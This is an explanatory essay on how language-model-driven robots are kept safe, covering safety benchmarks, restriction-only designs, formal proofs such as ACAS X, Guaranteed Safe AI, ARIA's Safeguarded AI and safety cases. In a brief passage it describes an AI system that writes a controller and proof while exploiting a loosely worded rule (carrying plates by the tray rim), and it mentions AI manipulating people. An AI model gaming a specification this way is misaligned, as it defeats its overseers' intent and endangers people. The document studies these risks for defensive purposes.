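*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's July 2026 model follows safety instructions and detects people nearby better than its predecessor and other leading models. In one test, it halted a humanoid robot when a person approached and resumed work once the area was clear. Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether models directing a robot's other software enforce constraints, monitor the surroundings and ask for clarification.

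When asked to find the moment an event occurred in a video, the new model was still off by 0.96 seconds on average. That may be good enough for tightening a light bulb, but a delivery robot moving at 2 metres per second travels almost 2 metres in that time. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature that stops a robot when people approach as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

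Another recent test, *Inspect Robots* (2026), gave six current models four unsafe instructions for a robot. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. Refusing in most trials is a low standard for such an obvious case, and it doesn't show that a model would detect a hazard such as a blanket on a heater during a harmless task. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) similarly argues that a model can answer a benchmark's safety questions correctly and still act dangerously, because a robot's own actions keep changing the risks around it.

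### Adding prohibitions and granting exceptions

Language makes it possible to protect people from hazards that no engineer listed. This gain can be large. In the trials with CORE, the filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none of the dangerous routes. A rule about nuts can also cover a dish the robot has never seen.

The drawback is that the failure set now depends on a model's judgement. Engineers can measure how much a wet floor weakens the brakes and add a margin, but they can't add a comparable margin for a model that mistakes a heater for a chest, because that error can't be measured as a distance. A second model with similar training may not catch the mistake. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate checks of the whole task, each action and each irreversible step. This gives a robot several chances to detect a hazard, but all the checks share one safety policy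 with the planner, so a gap in that policy affects them all.

Designers can limit the harm from a language model's mistakes by keeping the conventional safety filter and allowing the model only to add restrictions. If the model misses a hazard, the robot is no more dangerous than it would be without the model, unless people have come to rely on the model. If the model flags a hazard that isn't there, the robot stops or takes a detour, which is usually harmless but not always, as the stalled robotaxis show.

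This arrangement doesn't work for exceptions, which remove a restriction. A care robot may have to enter a normally private bathroom when someone has fallen, and the cube may enter the centre when the sign is green. If a robot mistakes a red sign for a green one, it does what the rule was meant to prevent. A model's judgement may therefore be good enough to impose a prohibition but not to lift one. Before lifting one, the robot should have confirmation from a person or from a signal that is hard to misread, such as a key card.

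## What does a proof of safety establish when the specification may be incomplete?

Engineers would like to prove that a machine obeys its safety rules, because a proof covers every case, including those nobody would think to test. But a proof starts from a model of the world and a specification, so it can't correct a gap in either.

### If the model holds

All such proofs have the same logical form:

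*If the machine starts in a permitted state and the world behaves as the model describes, then the machine never enters the failure set.*

For the delivery robot, the conditions might be that it starts with enough room to stop, that it brakes at 1 metre per second squared or more, and that the person stands still. As with the theorem about safety filters, a collision on a wet floor wouldn't show the proof to be wrong, because it breaks one of these conditions. A toppling load wouldn't either, because it isn't in the failure set.

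A mistake in the conditions can make a valid proof worthless. Suppose one line of the model sets the robot's braking at 1 metre per second squared or more, and another sets it at 0.5 or less. No robot can satisfy both, and any conclusion follows from contradictory conditions, so a proof checker will accept a proof that the robot never hits anyone. Engineers can guard against this by also showing that at least one realistic trajectory meets all the conditions.

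### The proof for ACAS X

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test of the method because its failure set is unusually clear. The US Federal Aviation Administration designed ACAS X to succeed the system that large passenger aircraft already carried. ACAS X advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It is meant to prevent near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

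ACAS X chooses its advice from a huge table of scores. The designers computed the scores with a large penalty for near-collisions. They also included a small penalty for each piece of advice, because pilots would not accept a system that interrupted them too often.

The table was too large to verify directly, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, derived a formula for the situations in which a given piece of advice is safe. They proved the formula correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and then compared the table with the formula.

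Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are flying towards each other, closing at 800 feet per second, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The model assumes that the aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared, until it reaches that speed. After t seconds, it has climbed at least

*25t − 25²/(2 × 8.05) ≈ 25t − 39 feet.*

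Climbing 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds, and the other aircraft must still be more than 500 feet away then. The advice is safe if the aircraft start at least 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before responding, they must start at least 8,900 feet apart.

The theorem, which *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates in compact notation, has the conditional form described above. In simplified form it is

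*(init ∧ L) → [repeat: new advice satisfying L, or none; accelerate; fly] no near-collision.*

Here "init" stands for basic facts about the starting situation, L is the formula for safe advice, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The model also assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, and that ACAS X has exact values for all positions and speeds.

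Jeannin and colleagues then checked the advice at all 648 billion points in the table. Assuming the pilot responds after 3 seconds, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, where the advice failed the safety condition although other advice would have met it. Some of the remaining 97.7% were also unsafe, because no available advice met the condition there.

In one counterexample, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both had continued, they would have passed with more than 700 feet of vertical separation. ACAS X advised the first pilot not to climb. If the pilot levelled off immediately and received no further advice, the other aircraft would descend to within 67 feet of the first aircraft's altitude just as the two met. The cause was largely an inaccurate estimate of when they would meet, and the designers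 began working to improve that estimate.

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were less serious because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore proved another theorem that allows for such corrections. This left between 32 million and 900 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. In one of them, both aircraft were descending and ACAS X advised the lower one to maintain its descent. No later advice could then prevent a near-collision, but telling the pilot to stop descending at the outset would have prevented it.

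The ACAS X team had independently found one of the faults through simulation, but the proof provided a standard for checking every point in the table. The comparison did not cover the situations between those points, where ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points and can give advice that differs from the advice at each of them.

The theorem also doesn't account for the ground. Advice to descend can satisfy the formula even when the aircraft is above a hillside, because the failure set doesn't include hitting the hill. ACAS X adjusts its scores near the ground, but the comparison didn't include those adjustments.

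The theorem also doesn't cover a pilot who disregards the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after air traffic control and the older avoidance system gave conflicting instructions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes a different assumption by modelling the encounter as a game between two pilots whose manoeuvres may interfere with each other. Such extensions make a theorem's conditions easier to meet, but they don't add missing harms to its failure set.

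### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar approach for AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than a collision-avoidance table. It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which describes the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

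The AI system itself can remain a black box. The case for the approach is that testing can miss serious failures, and good theory can make whole classes of failure rare. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. As engineers' understanding of bridges improved, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

The proposal grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows the levels for specifications, with added examples from the machines discussed so far.

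| Level | Specification | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | An observer decides whether a robot seems safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A robot constitution |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | No aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically |
| 4 | Logical formulas with some terms interpreted by neural networks | The cube must stay out of the centre cell |
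| 5 | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Kitchen rules that a person has checked one by one |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | |

Verifiers have levels from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can at least calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

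Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and hard to formalise. One of their suggestions is a causal definition like that of Beckers and colleagues, which needs a detailed causal model. Another is a measurable substitute for harm, but a system may improve the measure without reducing the harm. For example, a care robot that must minimise the falls it records could stay out of the patient's room. Learning the specification from human feedback is also limited because even unlimited data usually fits several specifications equally well.

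A stricter option is to require that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. This might suit a program that answers mathematical questions, but not a robot that has to make dinner. More practically, engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole machine instead of each component. Nobody can write a formula for recognising every pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise.

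AI systems could also suggest specifications, criticise them, and find cases that one candidate specification allows and another forbids. For the kitchen robot, such a system might compare "wash the gripper before touching a plate" with "wash it before touching anything" and point out that only the second requires washing before the robot touches the fridge handle.

One of the proposal's examples is a household robot whose specification lists tasks such as cleaning and fetching things, and requires that no harm come to people. This gives the goal but no way to formalise it, so the problems of the peanuts and the blanket on the heater remain unsolved. The proposal is more concrete about driverless cars. It combines a ranked set of rules with a smaller set that a backup system must still satisfy when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

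### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. An AI "gatekeeper" would check a system's actions before anyone relied on them, and ARIA hoped for broad agreement that powerful AI should operate only with such checks.

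In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also widened the programme's scope beyond the control of physical systems to include software, hardware and other fields.

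Dalrymple later handed the programme to Nora Ammann, as ARIA (2026) announced in April. In May, Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* and explained that the programme had changed partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties, under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team will then try to break the software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing gives the funding as £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

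ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and feedback is quick. It does not cite the difficulty of specifying physical safety. But software is also a much easier place to start, because engineers can inspect every line of a program and nobody can list everything in a kitchen. Ammann also points to a precedent, an earlier US programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a crewed helicopter. ARIA still plans to work on physical systems later, but its programme is due to end in 2027 and has yet to show that its methods work for a robot among people.

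### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics doubt that a model of the open world can ever be good enough to support a strong guarantee. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a theorem prover could use. Even if they did, software could hardly collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. For the delivery robot, those conditions would include the water on every tile and the wear on every tyre.

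In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that one type of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have tested models built on them. Another commenter objected that engineers mostly rely on measurements, and overbuild their systems to suppress effects they can't model. The objection seems right for robots, which need measurements of the floor as well as the laws of friction. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede that perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

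Omohundro argues more convincingly that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young shows that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large problems of this type in a reasonable time. Omohundro's point limits the force of this result, since a designer may be able to avoid the hard problems.

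Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could also let people do anything within a set range, instead of predicting their behaviour accurately, so that the proof must hold whatever they choose. Factory robots already use this method to allow for a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second. It works well for bodies because their speed and reach are limited. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what the equivalent would be for minds, which is much less clear. If an AI system might manipulate people, the range would need to include every way a person might react to what they read or hear.

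Proponents can also replace certainty with a probability. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps gives a probability of safety of at least

*(1 − ε)ⁿ.*

Suppose ε is one in a million and a robot takes ten steps a second. The guarantee is about 96% for one hour and only 75% for an eight-hour day. To guarantee 99.9% for the day, ε would have to be about 3.5 in a billion, which would be hard to support with evidence. The formula also covers only errors in the model, not the chance that the specification has left out a harm.

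Another reply is to check the model while the machine is running and switch to a backup when the model fails. This is useful because the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and a monitor can detect when one of them no longer holds. One critic, in another comment on the same post, overlooked this in calling the idea excellent but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Jeannin and colleagues suggested a similar component for ACAS X, which would check the advice in flight and replace it if it failed the safety condition.

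However, a monitor can check only what the sensors measure and the model represents. It might detect that the brakes are weaker than assumed, but if the model has no variable for heat, it won't detect that a blanket is lying on a heater. The backup must also be safe, and stopping is not always safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't replace road tests, which can reveal a hazard missing from every model. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans against people would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument applies to highly capable systems that plan to do harm, but a robot can also cause harm because it understands too little, as when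 it pulls a pitcher off a table.

The hardest objection to answer is that the specification may be incomplete. Another commenter on Dickson's essay agreed that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that the program will never send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown fault in someone else's server is quite different. The engineer would first have to describe every way in which the rest of the world could be harmed. Cautious models and probability bounds don't help with this, because both take the description of harm as given.

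Restricting a system to a narrow task helps because fewer kinds of harm are then possible. The two sides also come closest to agreeing about such systems. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

### When proofs become cheap

AI is making machine-checked proofs easier to produce. The work these proofs require has usually grown steeply with the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI to change that. Her programme is building tools for many AI agents to work in parallel on proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones. She argues that as proving becomes easier, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

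In mathematics, specifying a claim is still usually no harder than proving it. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one sentence to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. For machines that share space with people, it is more convincing that specifying is now harder than proving, but "specifying" then includes two different tasks, deciding what counts as harm and establishing how the world behaves.

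Much of the work on the ACAS X proof went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables, which AI could probably do much faster today. But a theorem prover can't show whether pilots really respond within 5 seconds, which has to be measured.

Safety can also be hard to prove. Ammann notes that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. One alternative is to train a second network to act as a certificate, which, much like a barrier function, is easier to check than to find.

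Gaps in a specification also become more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose an AI system writes both a robot's controller and the proof that it is safe. Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be much harder to trick than ordinary software tests, because a proof must cover every case. But the system can still exploit a badly written rule. If the rule is "touch no plate until the gripper is washed", a robot with raw chicken on its gripper could pick up a tray of plates by the tray's rim. It never touches a plate, so the proof is valid, but the next person to hold the tray gets bacteria from the chicken on their hands.

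### Safety cases

Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and car industries already use *safety cases* to deal with doubts that a proof leaves out. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

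Here is part of what a safety case for the delivery robot might contain:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers the ways the robot could injure people in this building | Hazard analysis, accident records, interviews with cleaners and porters | Hazards that nobody has encountered |
| The failure set covers every hazard on the list | Independent review | Loads that fall only when people stack them badly |
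| The brakes deliver at least 1 metre per second squared | Tests on every floor, wet and dry | Cleaning products that the tests left out |
| Under these conditions, the robot never hits anyone | Machine-checked proof | Differences between the proved design and the installed software |

The proof supports only the last claim. The others rest on evidence that can be strong or weak, and the engineers have to explain why it is good enough. If the evidence is too weak, they can test more, add a safety margin or keep the robot out of certain areas. A proof assumes the hazard list. A safety case can't show that the list is complete, but it does require someone to defend the claim that it is.

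Feakins and colleagues find that many safety cases for advanced AI models fall short of this. One claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Many also focus on the moment of release and infer that a model is safe because its developers found no problems. In aviation, by contrast, an aircraft is considered safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

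Safety cases can also become a formality, a problem engineers call "paper safety". A team that has already decided to release a robot can fill in the table above without seriously looking for hazards. Feakins and colleagues therefore want developers to start the safety case when a project begins and keep revising it until the system is retired.

After deployment, engineers can keep testing some of the claims by monitoring the robot. The delivery robot, for example, can record its braking at every stop. If its deceleration falls from 1.2 to 1.05 metres per second squared, one of the proof's conditions may soon fail, and engineers can slow the robot down or replace its tyres before anyone gets hurt.

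Harms that are missing from the failure set are harder to detect, because the robot's records may contain no sign of a problem. The engineers need reports from people nearby, including reports of near misses. If a porter mentions that a parcel slid off the robot and narrowly missed a patient's foot, the engineers can add falling loads to the hazard list, extend the failure set and redo the safety proof. Proofs that take little work are an advantage here, since engineers can repeat them each time they learn of a new hazard.
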